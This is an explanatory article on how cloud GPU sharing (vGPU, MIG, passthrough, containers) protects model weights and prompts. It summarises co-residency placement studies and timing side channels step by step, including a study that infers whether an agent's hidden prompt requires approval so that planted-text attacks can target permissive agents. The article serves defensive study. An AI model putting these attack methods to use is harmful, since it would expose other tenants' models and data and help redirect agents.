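# Confidentiality of Model Weights and User Data in Shared Cloud Data Centres, and What Virtualisation Isolates

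## What tenants share in a cloud data centre and what isolation is meant to protect

Cloud computing means renting computers over a network. A provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft owns the data centre, and customers pay by the hour or by the request to run software in it. Many companies run their artificial intelligence models this way, since the graphics processing units (GPUs) that large models need are expensive and a single customer rarely keeps one busy all day. Providers use the idle time by putting several customers on the same hardware. A customer whose workload runs on this shared hardware is a tenant, and two tenants are co-resident when their workloads run on the same physical server or the same GPU.

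Tenants have model weights and user data to keep secret. Model weights are the billions of numbers produced by training, and anyone who copies them has the model. User data consists of the prompts people send (which may contain medical notes or unreleased source code), the answers, and the intermediate values the machine computes to produce those answers.

Virtualisation is meant to keep tenants apart. A virtual machine (VM) is a software-defined computer with its own operating system, and a hypervisor is the program that runs several VMs on one server and controls which memory and devices each can access. A container is a lighter alternative, an isolated group of processes that shares the host's operating-system kernel and usually its GPU driver, the software that operates the GPU. This section concerns what a neighbouring tenant can learn. The provider is a separate concern because an ordinary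 hypervisor can read its VMs' memory. A tenant who distrusts the provider needs confidential computing, in which hardware encrypts the VM's memory and signs a statement of what is running.

### One request, from storage to answer

Suppose a company rents a server to run a language model with 14 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 28 gigabytes. The server reads them from a disk or a network store, where the provider has probably encrypted them, and decrypts them because no processor can compute on encrypted weights at a useful speed. The unencrypted weights go into main memory, which is attached to the server's central processor (CPU). The program then copies them into the GPU's own memory over the PCIe bus, the link between a CPU and its add-on devices. *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, describes this as the usual order for any program written in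 CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU programming system: reserve GPU memory, copy the data in, run the computation, and copy the results back. Operating systems tend to keep recently read files in main memory, so unencrypted weights may be in main memory and GPU memory at the same time.

The prompt follows a similar path. It crosses the internet encrypted, and the front-end software decrypts it. The serving program then holds the prompt as plain text in main memory, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with a number) and sends the numbers to the GPU. In the prefill phase, the GPU processes the prompt's tokens together. In the decode phase, it produces the answer one token at a time. For every token it has processed, the GPU stores intermediate values, called keys and values, in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for later tokens. Each new output token goes back over the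 bus to main memory, where the program turns it into text and encrypts it before sending it to the user.

The KV cache grows with the conversation. For the common design, its size in bytes is 2 × layers × key-value heads × head width × bytes per number × tokens. The 2 counts one key and one value, and heads are the parallel units in each layer that draw on earlier tokens. A model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads of width 128 and two-byte numbers needs 131,072 bytes per token, or about 13 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) note in *PAGE404* that long sequences and large batches quickly make the cache too large for a GPU, so developers must either cap the length or move data back and forth between GPU and main memory. The cache is not readable as text, but because the model computed it from the text, someone who held both the cache and the weights could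 probably reconstruct much of the prompt.

Virtualisation can create two more copies of the weights and KV cache. When an operator moves a running VM between servers, the hypervisor sends the VM's main memory, processor state and share of GPU memory to the new host, according to NVIDIA's *vGPU Features*. Suspending a VM writes the same data to disk. In both cases, the operator decides whether to encrypt the data as it is sent or written.

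### Ways of renting a GPU

How much of this path a tenant shares depends on the lease. A tenant that leases a whole server has sole use of its processors, GPUs and memory, and shares only the data centre's network and storage with other tenants.

GPU passthrough gives one VM direct, exclusive use of a physical GPU. According to *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata*, documentation from the Kata Containers project, which runs containers inside lightweight VMs, the driver in that VM is the only software with access to the card. This exclusivity applies only to the card, so a machine with eight GPUs can host eight passthrough tenants that share the same CPUs and main memory.

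NVIDIA's vGPU technology lets several VMs use one GPU. A manager program in the hypervisor reserves a fixed amount of GPU memory for each VM, and NVIDIA states that this memory stays reserved until the operator removes the vGPU. The VMs take turns on the compute units. By default, the scheduler gives the VMs turns in order, skipping idle ones; under two other settings, each VM keeps its share of time even when idle. NVIDIA gives the default scheduling frequency as 480 hertz with fewer than eight vGPUs and 960 hertz with eight or more, so each turn lasts roughly one or two milliseconds. Jin, Guo and Zhang, in *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, list Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Vultr as sellers of such VMs. On the A10, which they call the usual choice for this, a vGPU commonly has 4 to 12 gigabytes of memory, too little for the 14-billion-parameter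 model above unless its owner compresses the weights.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a card by space instead of time, splitting it into up to seven partitions that run simultaneously. According to NVIDIA, each partition has its own compute units, ports on the on-chip crossbar that connects them to memory, level-2 cache banks, memory controllers and memory buses. A provider can assign a partition to a VM or container. On two recent server cards, the RTX PRO 6000 and RTX PRO 4500 Blackwell, several VMs can take turns using one partition.

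The operating system isolates containers from one another. Programs in two containers that use the same unpartitioned GPU take turns on it by default, much as VMs do under vGPU. Even if each container has its own MIG partition, both call the same driver in the host's kernel. On NVIDIA's Grace Hopper superchip, which joins a CPU and a GPU on one module, containers with MIG partitions provide the strongest separation available between tenants of one GPU because, as Nazaraliyev and colleagues point out, vGPU does not support the superchip's Arm-based processor.

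Customers with an account on a shared inference service rent less than any other tenant because they have no machine of their own. Requests from many customers go to one running copy of a model, which commonly processes them in the same batch and keeps their KV caches in the same GPU memory. No hypervisor or GPU partition separates these customers, so the serving program's bookkeeping alone must keep their data apart. The provider usually owns the weights, so customers need isolation to protect only their prompts and answers.

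### How page tables and the IOMMU separate memory

For tenants in VMs, isolation starts with address translation. Programs do not use the physical addresses of memory chips. They use virtual addresses, and the processor looks each one up in a page table, a map that divides memory into blocks called pages. On a virtualised server the lookup has two stages:

1. The guest operating system's page table turns the program's virtual address into a guest-physical address, which is a position in the memory of that VM.
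2. A second-stage page table, which the hypervisor controls and the guest cannot write, turns the guest-physical address into a real one.

A guest can write any addresses into its own page table, because the hardware passes every result through the second stage of translation. If the second stage has no entry for an address, the access fails and control passes to the hypervisor. Another tenant's pages have no entry there, so the guest has no address that reaches them.

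A GPU reads and writes main memory by direct memory access (DMA), without the CPU copying each byte, so the CPU's page tables do not restrict which addresses it can reach. The input/output memory management unit (IOMMU) provides that restriction. It translates the addresses that a device issues and allows access only to those that system software has permitted. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the IOMMU first checks a small cache of recent translations and, if the entry is missing, reads through several levels of page tables in main memory. Under passthrough, the hypervisor fills those tables with the VM's own pages. If a tenant programs the GPU to copy from a neighbour's address, the tenant gets a fault and no data.

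The Address Translation Service lets a GPU keep its own cache of address translations. When the GPU needs to reach main memory, it checks this cache first. If it finds no translation, it sends the virtual address to the IOMMU, receives a physical address and stores it. Later transfers use the stored address directly, which saves time but means that the host relies on the GPU's hardware to send only addresses that the IOMMU has given it.

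Each running GPU program has its own page tables for GPU memory, separate from the CPU's, and the driver sets them up. When containers share a driver, that one piece of privileged software writes the tables for all of them, so a fault in it endangers every container on the machine.

### Why timing gets past the barrier

These mechanisms control which addresses a tenant may read, but how long a permitted read takes still depends partly on what other tenants are doing.

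The clearest case is the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. In a technique called Prime+Probe, the attacker fills one section of a cache with their own data, waits, and then times how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read means something pushed the data out, which suggests the victim used an address that maps to that section. The attacker reads only their own memory and breaks no access rule. The technique began on CPUs, and Gu and colleagues cite earlier work that adapted it to GPUs. It also works on translation buffers, which are small caches that hold recent address lookups.

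Buses and memory controllers keep little trace of past traffic, but they leak information because simultaneous transfers slow each other down. On the workstation that Song and colleagues used, two GPUs used separate IOMMU units with separate translation caches, yet their transfers and page-table lookups all went through one memory controller. A scheduler can also leak information, since how long a tenant waits for its next turn may depend on how long the others ran.

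So the channels open to an attacker depend on whether tenants use a component in turn or at the same time. Jin and colleagues argue that time-sliced vGPU rules out any channel on the GPU that needs both tenants active at once, but leaves those that rely on entries still in a cache or translation buffer when one VM's turn ends and the next begins. MIG is nearly the reverse. Its partitions run at the same time on separate banks of cache, so an attacker has to look for a component that NVIDIA did not divide.

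The table sets each form of rental against the parts of the machine. "At once" means that tenants can use a part simultaneously.

| Rental form | GPU compute units | GPU memory space | GPU level-2 cache | The GPU's PCIe link | GPU driver | Host cache and memory controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole server | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| GPU passthrough | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate | Shared at once |
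| Time-sliced vGPU | Shared in turn | Separate | Shared in turn | Shared in turn | Separate in each VM, under one manager shared at once | Shared at once |
| MIG partition | Separate | Separate | Separate | Shared at once | Separate in VMs, shared at once by containers | Shared at once |
| Containers on one undivided GPU | Shared in turn | Shared at once | Shared in turn | Shared in turn | Shared at once | Shared at once |
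| Account on an inference service | Shared at once | Shared at once | Shared at once | Shared at once | Shared at once | Shared at once |

The table shows typical arrangements, and real servers depart from it. The last column can overstate what tenants share, because a server with two processors has memory controllers on each, and two tenants may use different ones. In other cases it understates sharing. NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, can still join cards that belong to different VMs, and *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) studied that situation on Google Cloud. NVIDIA's list of the resources dedicated to a MIG partition does not mention translation buffers. It also leaves out a set of counters on Grace Hopper that trigger the movement of data from main memory to the GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that all partitions share these counters.

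### Contents, patterns and how researchers score them

A breach of addressing lets an attacker read the victim's data directly, such as the bytes of a weight matrix or a line of a prompt. Timing reveals only patterns, such as when the victim was active, for how long and how heavily, and the attacker has to infer the rest. A common way to do this is fingerprinting, in which the attacker records the patterns of known models or programs in advance and looks for the closest match to the victim's, so the result can only be one of those already recorded.

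An attacker can sometimes infer secret data from a program's pattern of memory accesses. If the bits of a secret key determine which addresses a program accesses, the sequence of addresses reveals the key. *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues, 2009) cites earlier attacks that recovered RSA and AES encryption keys in this way from other processes on the same machine. Most of a language model's arithmetic accesses the same addresses in the same order whatever the values of the weights, so it is hard to see how an attacker could copy the weights from timing alone. Timing can reveal the length of an answer, however, because each extra token requires another decode step, which takes measurable time. In models that send different tokens through different parts of the network, the route also depends on the input.

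All this concerns side channels, measurable effects from which an observer infers something about a victim who does not cooperate. A covert channel uses the same kind of effect with a cooperating sender. Ristenpart and colleagues built one between two VMs that shared a hard disk. The sender read from random places on the disk to send a 1 and did nothing to send a 0. The receiver timed its own reads, which took longer during a 1. Covert channels prove that a boundary leaks and allow the leak rate to be measured, but that rate is easy to misread because it assumes a cooperating sender. To steal weights through a covert channel, an attacker would first need malicious software running beside those weights, inside the victim's own environment. Even then, at a kilobyte per second, sending the 28 gigabytes from the earlier example would take about 324 days.

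Three scores recur in the experiments. F1 combines precision (the share of the attacker's identifications that are right) with recall (the share of true cases that the attacker finds) as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is high only when both are. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen case of one kind gives a higher reading than a randomly chosen case of the other, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, such as the true and estimated lengths of a set of answers. It reaches 1 when the order is exactly right, even if every estimate is twice the true length. Each score applies only to the conditions of its test, so an F1 of 0.9 among ten models on a quiet machine does not imply the same score among a thousand models on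 a busy one.

### How an attacker comes to share a machine with a victim

The provider's scheduler assigns each VM or container to a server, so tenants do not choose who shares it with them. An attacker targeting a particular company must first get placed on the same server. Ristenpart and colleagues divided this attack into two steps, placement and extraction, and tried both on Amazon's Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2).

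Placing a VM on the same server as a target took little effort. Amazon assigned internal network addresses by zone and machine type, so the researchers could estimate from a target's address what kind of VM to launch, and where. They could then check quickly whether they had succeeded, because one privileged VM on every server relayed the traffic of the others, and two VMs that shared a relay had to be on the same server. They confirmed this check using the disk channel, which carried a five-bit message correctly between 60 of 62 ordered pairs of VMs, with one wrong bit in each of the other two.

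Brute force had moderate success. The researchers launched 1,785 probe VMs, most of them over 18 days in sets of 20, and reached the servers of 141 of 1,686 target websites (8.4%). Timing the launch worked far better against a chosen target, because EC2 tended to put VMs that started around the same time on the same machines. When the researchers launched 20 probes within about five minutes of a new victim VM, they reached it in 12 of 30 attempts. In a separate trial, probes were still finding victims at about the same rate two days after the victims had started. An attacker may also be able to trigger a launch by flooding a website with visits, so that its owner's auto-scaling software starts new VMs. Most of the victims were the researchers' own accounts, but they also reached demonstration servers that a company had started for them. They never saw two of the largest VM types on one machine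 and assumed that such VMs had a server each, which is relevant to large models today.

Those network tricks soon stopped working. Providers adopted virtual private clouds, which hide internal addresses from other customers. In 2015 two groups asked whether the problem had gone away. Xu, Wang and Wu (2015), in *A Measurement Study on Co-residence Threat inside the Cloud*, found a new way to achieve co-residency inside Amazon-style private networks. Varadarajan, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds*, ran at least 190 trials on each of EC2, Google Compute Engine and Microsoft Azure, and compared the results with a scheduler that places every VM at random. With N machines, v victim VMs on different machines and a attacker VMs, random placement gives at least one meeting with probability

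1 − (1 − v/N)^a

If virtual machines were placed at random across an assumed 1,000 physical machines, the chance that at least one of 20 attacker virtual machines would share a physical machine with a single victim would be 2%. In real clouds, some launch strategies achieved this ten times as often as they would have under random placement, and cost up to $114 less for the same chance of success.

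Later studies examined serverless platforms, where customers upload small functions and the provider runs them in containers on machines it chooses. Zhao, Morrison and colleagues studied Google Cloud Run in *Everywhere All at Once* (2024). They told servers apart by boot time, which few servers in a data centre share. They calculated it from the processor's timestamp counter, which starts from zero at boot and ticks at a fixed rate. They then sent bursts of requests to their own functions so that the platform would spread copies over many servers. In three American data centres, the attacker always shared a host with at least one of the victim's instances, and shared hosts with 61% to 100% of them. In the largest data centre, where they counted at least 1,702 hosts, the attacker ran instances on 904 at once for an estimated $23. Google classed the finding as an abuse risk.

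Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *Bit of a Close Talker*, got a similar result on Microsoft's Azure Functions. They deployed 64 attack functions, which ran on an average of 230 machines, and shared a machine with the victim in all five tries. All the experiments cost less than $25 in total. The sample was small, with five tries in one region on the cheapest plan, and the victim was again the researchers' own account, but the method required no special access.

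Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2025) report in *From Colocation to Exfiltration* that providers have doubted such attacks work outside the laboratory, questioning whether attackers can achieve co-residency and whether they can pick out a signal amid the noise of other tenants. Zhao and Fletcher (2024) addressed the second doubt in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* by carrying out a cache attack on Cloud Run, although they needed new techniques to do it.

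A tenant can avoid sharing a server with other customers by reserving a whole one. For a modest workload of 30 million short requests a year, Shao and colleagues put the cheapest dedicated host at $323 a month on Amazon and $444 on Azure, compared with $17 and $33 for serverless. Providers could also change the scheduler to keep each customer on as few shared servers as possible. When the same group simulated this with 50 attacker accounts, co-location succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 100% under a scheduler modelled on Cloud Run's.

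None of these studies concerned GPUs, and nobody appears to have published an equivalent measurement for a GPU cloud. Most attacks on shared GPUs assume that the attacker already shares hardware with the victim. Jin and colleagues assume that both have vGPUs on the same card, Zhang and colleagues that their VMs have GPUs joined by NVLink, and Song and colleagues that both tenants' GPUs use one memory controller. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) presents a technique that a placement study could use. It lets an ordinary tenant recognise a rented GPU by timing how long each of its compute units takes to reach different regions of memory. On an RTX 5090, the resulting map barely changed during six hours at full load, and the correlation between measurements never fell below 0.9997. The technique is meant to let customers check that they got the card they paid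 for, but two tenants taking turns on one GPU could presumably compare maps and discover that they share it. Passthrough tenants on neighbouring cards could not detect their proximity this way, because each would measure a different chip.

An attacker's odds of sharing a machine with a target could be higher or lower on a GPU cloud. Fewer servers have GPUs, which helps the attacker. With 100 machines instead of 1,000, the random-placement formula gives 18% instead of 2%. But GPU time costs far more than the few dollars these experiments needed, and GPUs are scarce, so none may be available when the attacker needs to launch. The developers with the most valuable weights also tend to rent whole servers, which leaves no room for an attacker on the same machine. Tenants who rent part of a GPU, or one GPU out of eight, don't have this protection, and there is no published figure for their risk.

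## Laboratory experiments on a GPU that tenants use in turn

Tenants who share an undivided GPU, through vGPU or from containers, normally take turns using it in short periods called time slices. The attacker's program never runs at the same time as the victim's, so it cannot detect the victim's traffic on the PCIe bus or the GPU's internal network by competing with it.

Two kinds of evidence remain after the GPU switches from the victim's program to the attacker's: the entries the victim left in caches and translation buffers, and the length of the victim's turn, during which the attacker's program had to wait. Neither contains any of the victim's data, although GPU memory would if a faulty driver passed it on without clearing it.

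### Early attacks and the GPU's own counters

The earliest attacks used a more direct source of information, the GPU's performance counters, which tally events such as memory reads and cache hits so that programmers can tune their code. In *Rendered Insecure* (2018), Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues ran a spy program beside a neural network on an NVIDIA GPU, read the counters while the network was working, and worked out parts of its structure, such as the number of neurons in a layer. The victim network was a small benchmark program, according to *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026). The spy and the victim were ordinary programs under one operating system, so the attack crossed only the boundary between processes, although the 2018 paper presents it as a threat to clouds. The two programs also did not strictly take turns, because the GPUs tested could run two CUDA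 programs at once if there was room for both.

According to UC Riverside's *Discovering new type of vulnerabilities affecting Graphical Processing Units* (2020), NVIDIA responded with a security bulletin and a driver patch that let only privileged users read the counters. The patch helps on a machine where an administrator controls the driver, but a tenant is the administrator of their own VM and so is a privileged user there.

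In *Leaky DNN* (2020), Wei, Zhang and colleagues exploited this gap. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the attackers installed an older, unpatched driver in their own VM and read the counters from there. They inferred design details of three networks training in another VM on the same GPU: a simple multilayer perceptron and two image classifiers, ZFNet and VGG16. A survey by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, instead describes the leak as delays when the GPU switches between programs, and lists layer dimensions among the details recovered.

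An attack can also work without counters. In 2019, Liu, Wei and colleagues, in *Side Channel Attacks in Computation Offloading Systems with GPU Virtualization*, shared an Intel graphics processor built into a desktop CPU between two VMs. The attacker's VM repeatedly ran a tiny program (read a number, square it, write it back) and recorded how long each run took. Given a series of 1,000 timings, a classifier identified with 100% accuracy which of five known image-recognition networks was processing images in the other VM. The paper attributes the slowdown in the attacker's program to contention for memory and compute units. But Intel's design gives one VM all the compute units at a time, so much of the delay was probably the attacker waiting for the victim's turn to end. Telling apart five networks on a weak desktop chip is an easy test, though the attack did cross a VM boundary.

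### Translation buffers under vGPU

Jin and colleagues presented the most careful cross-VM experiment at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. Their attack is new in that it targets vGPU as providers now sell it, without counters or an outdated driver. Given the work in 2019 and 2020, this is narrower than their description of it as the first side-channel attack on virtualised GPUs in cloud settings.

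Translation lookaside buffers store the results of recent address lookups so that the GPU doesn't have to repeat a slow search of its page tables. The NVIDIA A10 has three levels of these buffers, and all its compute units share the last one. The last level has 256 sets of eight entries, and a fixed formula assigns every virtual address to a set.

The attack is a form of Prime+Probe:

1. The attacker's program looks up enough of its own addresses to fill all 256 sets.
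2. It loops until it sees a jump in the GPU's clock, which means that another VM has had a turn.
3. It looks up the same addresses again and times each set, to find those where the victim pushed entries out.

The buffer always discards the least recently used entry, so the researchers could go through the entries in reverse order and tell from the delay how many of the eight had disappeared. Each round produces 256 numbers between 0 and 8. This finer scale was necessary because a program drawing graphics touches nearly every set in a single slice. The work takes about 105 microseconds, which fits easily into the attacker's own turn, since the shortest slice they measured was about a millisecond.

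Jin and colleagues chose translation buffers over the GPU's data cache because a victim can overwrite the whole cache within one slice, which leaves nothing to distinguish. Translation buffers cover much more memory, so they fill more slowly. Jin and colleagues also found that a program under vGPU uses the same virtual addresses every time it runs, even with address randomisation on, so the victim's pattern is more repeatable than it would be on an ordinary machine.

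Filling the buffer was hard, however. Under vGPU, CUDA hands out memory only in pages of 2 megabytes, and one buffer entry covers 16 neighbouring pages, or 32 megabytes. To be able to fill any set it chose, the attacker needed

32 MB × 8 entries × 256 sets = 64 GB

of addresses, all backed by real GPU memory. An A10 vGPU usually has 4 to 12 gigabytes, and the whole card has only 24. The researchers overcame this by obtaining memory in smaller pages, which cut the requirement to about 2 gigabytes. They confirmed that the same method works in rented VMs on Microsoft Azure, Vultr and Alibaba Cloud. The memory limit had never been a security feature, and it did not act as one for long.

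They then tried two attacks on their own server, where an A10 gave each VM an 8-gigabyte share under the default scheduler. In one, the victim was playing the shooting game Counter-Strike 2 in a VM. To find out whether the player was hiding at a particular spot, the attacker moved a character near it and watched for a change in the victim's GPU activity. The researchers checked six hiding places on each of four maps. The change measured between 0.062 and 0.157 at the true place and never exceeded 0.025 at the others. The true place stood out clearly, but the researchers had to choose the most informative sets and the threshold for each map in advance, and they tested one true hiding place per map.

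The other victim was browsing the web on a virtual desktop. The researchers recorded the patterns of 100 popular websites in one VM, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on recordings of a different VM, with 20 visits per site. The classifier identified the correct site 91% of the time on average. It was right on every visit for 44 sites, and on nine visits out of 20 for the worst two. Most errors were between similar sites, such as outlook.com and live.com. The victim visited only sites on the list, so the test did not measure how often the classifier would mistake an unknown page for a known one.

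Neither case study targeted model weights or any AI workload. Both victims were drawing graphics, which suits the A10 vGPUs that clouds rent out as virtual desktops. It is unclear what the method would reveal about a language model. A model that reads all its weights for every token would touch much the same sets each time, so an attacker might learn only roughly how much memory it uses and how quickly it produces tokens.

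The researchers did not attack anyone in a production cloud. They rented VMs on Azure and Alibaba Cloud, recorded activity in the translation buffer without running a victim of their own, and found very little background activity. They argue that an attacker would face less background noise on a shared GPU than on a shared CPU, because GPU time is expensive, few tenants share a card, and people shut down their VMs when they finish. That is plausible, but the low activity may also mean that nobody else was using the card at the time.

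After receiving a working demonstration, NVIDIA decided that the issue was not a bug and lifted its embargo on the findings in March 2025. This is right in a narrow sense, because the attack breaks no access rule. NVIDIA also told the researchers that newer GPU designs will isolate translation buffers better, but this does not protect the cards already in data centres. Clearing the buffer after every time slice would stop the attack on these cards, but only NVIDIA can add that to its closed software, and each program would have to rebuild its translations hundreds of times a second. Jin and colleagues doubt that providers would accept the slowdown.

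### The length of a turn as a signal

Better isolation of the translation buffer would not hide the other kind of evidence, the length of the victim's turn. The scheduler lets a program give up the GPU early if it has nothing left to run, so the length of a turn depends on the work the program does in it. Kim and colleagues based their attack on turn length alone.

The researchers first measured the maximum length of a time slice, which NVIDIA does not publish for its default scheduler. Their test program only counted in a loop and recorded the time before and after. They lengthened the loop in small steps while another program kept the GPU busy. Loops of up to 2 milliseconds took as long as they did on an idle GPU. At 2.1 milliseconds the measured time jumped, because the loop no longer fitted into one slice and had to wait while the other program took its turn. The limit was the same on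 all three cards they tested.

The attacker therefore runs a loop of 2.5 milliseconds. It is always slightly too long for one slice, so the scheduler cuts it once and places a single victim slice in the gap (hence the "sandwich" in the name). The measured time is

loop (2.5 ms) + victim's slice + overhead (about 0.2 ms)

and subtraction gives the victim's slice. A reading of 3.2 milliseconds, for instance, means that the victim ran for 0.5. Repeating this thousands of times produces a record of how the victim's work rises and falls. The loop uses almost no memory or cache, so defences that watch for unusual cache activity would probably miss it.

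The victims were 20 image classifiers from three families, VGG, ResNet and ShuffleNet V2, all available in a standard PyTorch training script. Each layer requires its own computations, so a network with more layers or wider ones produces a different pattern of activity over time. The researchers recorded 100 training passes of each network and trained a separate classifier on the recordings to identify which network produced a new pass. The F1 score averaged 94.40% across the three cards, while random guessing would be right about 5% of the time. The score was similar whether the victim trained on the same pictures that the attacker had used for the recordings (94.80%) or on different ones (94.00%), so the signal comes from the network's structure and not from its data.

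The attack was considerably less effective when other programs were running on the GPU. On one card, the researchers added one, two or three copies of a benchmark program. F1 averaged 85.87% when the number of copies was the same during recording and attack, and 67.67% when it differed. The average across all nine combinations was 73.74%. The lowest F1 was 50.16%, with one copy during recording and three during the attack. Kim and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use NVIDIA's monitoring tool to count the active programs and choose matching recordings. That may work for an attacker's program on the same host, but a tenant in a VM would not normally see the processes of other VMs.

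The attacker and the victim in these experiments were two processes, not two VMs, on one desktop-class laboratory machine with consumer graphics cards (an RTX 2080 Ti, an RTX 3080 and an RTX 4090). The experiments therefore crossed the boundary between processes, which is also roughly what separates containers on an undivided GPU.

The raw signal probably exists between VMs too. Jin and colleagues detected the end of another VM's turn from a jump in the GPU's clock, which also gave them the turn's approximate length. They used these lengths to work out which scheduler two production clouds, Azure and Vultr, were running. The lengths varied widely on both, which indicates the default setting. A paying tenant can therefore make nearly the same measurement that was used to identify the 20 networks. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to identify a model this way in a production cloud.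 It would be harder there because, with several active neighbours, the attacker would measure the sum of their turns.

The same test suggests a defence that providers already have. Jin and colleagues found almost no variation in slice length under vGPU's two other settings, equal share and fixed share, so an attacker would have little to measure. Kim and colleagues also recommend equal turns. However, this wastes GPU time whenever a tenant has less than a full slice of work, and it would not remove the entries left in translation buffers. NVIDIA replied to Kim and colleagues that such channels are hard to eliminate without a large loss of performance, and that customers with very sensitive workloads should use MIG or confidential computing to keep untrusted programs off the same GPU.

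### Inferring a language model's instructions

*PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, November 2026) applies the same measurement to a language model answering requests. It studies agents, which are language models that can act through tools, for example by deleting files or sending messages. An operator may use a hidden prompt to instruct the agent to ask for approval before a consequential action, or to go ahead without asking. An attacker who plans to trick agents with planted text would want to know which ones act without asking.

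The leak depends on the design of mixture-of-experts models, in which a small routing component sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The choice of experts depends on everything the model has read so far, including the hidden instruction. Some software runs each chosen expert as a separate piece of work, so different choices take different amounts of time. In the first experiment, on an unpartitioned A100 card, the attacker timed the model processing the same task text under each instruction. The model was about 83 milliseconds faster, on average, with the cautious instruction than with the permissive one. Both instructions were equally long, and the model had processed them and stored the results in its KV cache before the measurement began.

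In the largest experiment, which covered 120 scenarios, the attacker identified the correct setting 94.17% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even on tasks where the model made the same decision under both instructions, the attacker was right 88.82% of the time, so the timing revealed information that the answers did not. The model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion parameters, so this is the only one of these experiments to use the kind of model that companies now rent GPUs to run.

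The attacker had many advantages, however. They knew both candidate instructions word for word, the agent's current task and the order of requests, and had recorded the same model doing the same tasks on the same card. Requests arrived one at a time, and there was no third tenant. The attacker and the victim were again two processes, sharing a whole A100 in the first experiment and a single MIG partition of an A100 in the later two. Neither an observer in a neighbouring partition nor one on the server's other GPU detected anything.

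The attack was also easy to notice because it raised the victim's typical response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds. When the attacker paused for longer between measurements, the response time fell to 3.8 seconds, but accuracy dropped to 62.50%. An operator whose service suddenly took three times as long to respond would presumably investigate, but might not suspect an attack.

Common serving software may not leak in this way. Fu and colleagues also examined vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, which combines the experts' work into a fixed sequence of operations. The sequence never changed in 360 decode steps. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the attack observed the prefill phase and the check covered decode. Fu and colleagues also tried removing the instruction from the prompt and having a separate program enforce it after the model answered, which reduced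 the attacker's success to about the level of guessing. This defence works when the possible actions are few and well defined, as they were in the test, but is much harder to apply to an agent with open-ended tools.

### What architecture recovery amounts to

Kim and colleagues' classifier returns one of 20 model names. An attacker who sees "ResNet-50" learns which published design a company is training, and can download that design from the internet, but does not get the weights that the company paid to produce. If the design is secret, the classifier can only name whichever of the 20 looks most similar. Kim and colleagues nevertheless describe an attacker who exfiltrates the victim's trained model, and papers in this field often describe such attacks as stealing or recovering a model.

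*Leaky DNN* went further because it inferred the properties of layers instead of just choosing from a list, so an attacker could in principle use its approach on an unpublished design. However, it depended on performance counters and an old driver, and the most complex model it attacked was VGG16, a design from 2014. None of the later attacks has reproduced this kind of recovery with timing alone. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an attack, BarraCUDA, that extracted some weights from an NVIDIA GPU, but it did so by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions with a probe held to the card, which a tenant renting a VM cannot do.

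The lack of tests on large models is a major gap in the evidence. The biggest of the 20 image classifiers has about 144 million parameters, roughly a hundredth of the 14-billion-parameter model used as an example earlier. Larger models might be harder to tell apart by the length of their turns. Kim and colleagues found that their readings became noisier when a single piece of the victim's work outlasted a slice, because the scheduler then split it into one full slice and a remainder. A model that works in long pieces would fill slice after slice to the two-millisecond limit, and full slices all look the same. Language models, however, have a regular rhythm of decode steps that image classifiers lack, and this may help an attacker. It would take an experiment to find out which effect is stronger.

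It is just as uncertain how well the attacks would work on busy servers. Training repeats the same computation for hours, so an attacker can keep trying, whereas a service that answers customers handles prompts of different lengths, groups them into changing batches, and may share the card with neighbours who come and go. The noise in the published tests was at most three copies of one benchmark program, and even that halved the accuracy in the worst case. Jin and colleagues describe no third VM running during their two case studies, and Fu and colleagues excluded other tenants. None of these groups tested an attack on a language model running on a time-sliced GPU in a production cloud, which is the case that matters most to a company deciding whether to rent such a GPU.

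## Laboratory experiments on a GPU divided into hardware partitions

Tenants can each have a MIG partition with its own compute units, cache banks and memory controllers, instead of taking turns on a whole GPU. Because of this separation, NVIDIA promises cloud providers in its user guide that "one client cannot impact the work or scheduling of other clients".

NVIDIA is more specific about its H100, a data-centre GPU of the Hopper generation released in 2022. According to Gu and colleagues, its H100 white paper on confidential computing lists cache attacks as mitigated and MIG as a supported configuration. NVIDIA had not yet released the driver that combines MIG with confidential computing when Gu and colleagues ran their tests, so their results apply only to MIG without confidential computing.

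The experiments support a narrower claim than the user guide makes. MIG stops one tenant's work from pushing another's data out of the cache, and most published GPU cache attacks depend on pushing data out in this way. But researchers have found several components that all partitions still share, and one kind of instruction that takes effect in every partition at once. They used these to measure another tenant's activity but never to read its memory.

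### What the partitions stop

Gu and colleagues tested the cache claim on an H100. They filled the level-2 cache of one partition with their own data, then read, wrote, started computations and managed memory in another partition. None of the cached data disappeared in 1,000 repetitions, so Prime+Probe does not work on this cache between partitions.

The one exception was that when a program in any partition shut down its connection to the GPU, the card emptied the level-2 cache of every partition. An attacker could use this to learn that some program on the card had just ended, but this reveals little because most programs shut down their connection only once.

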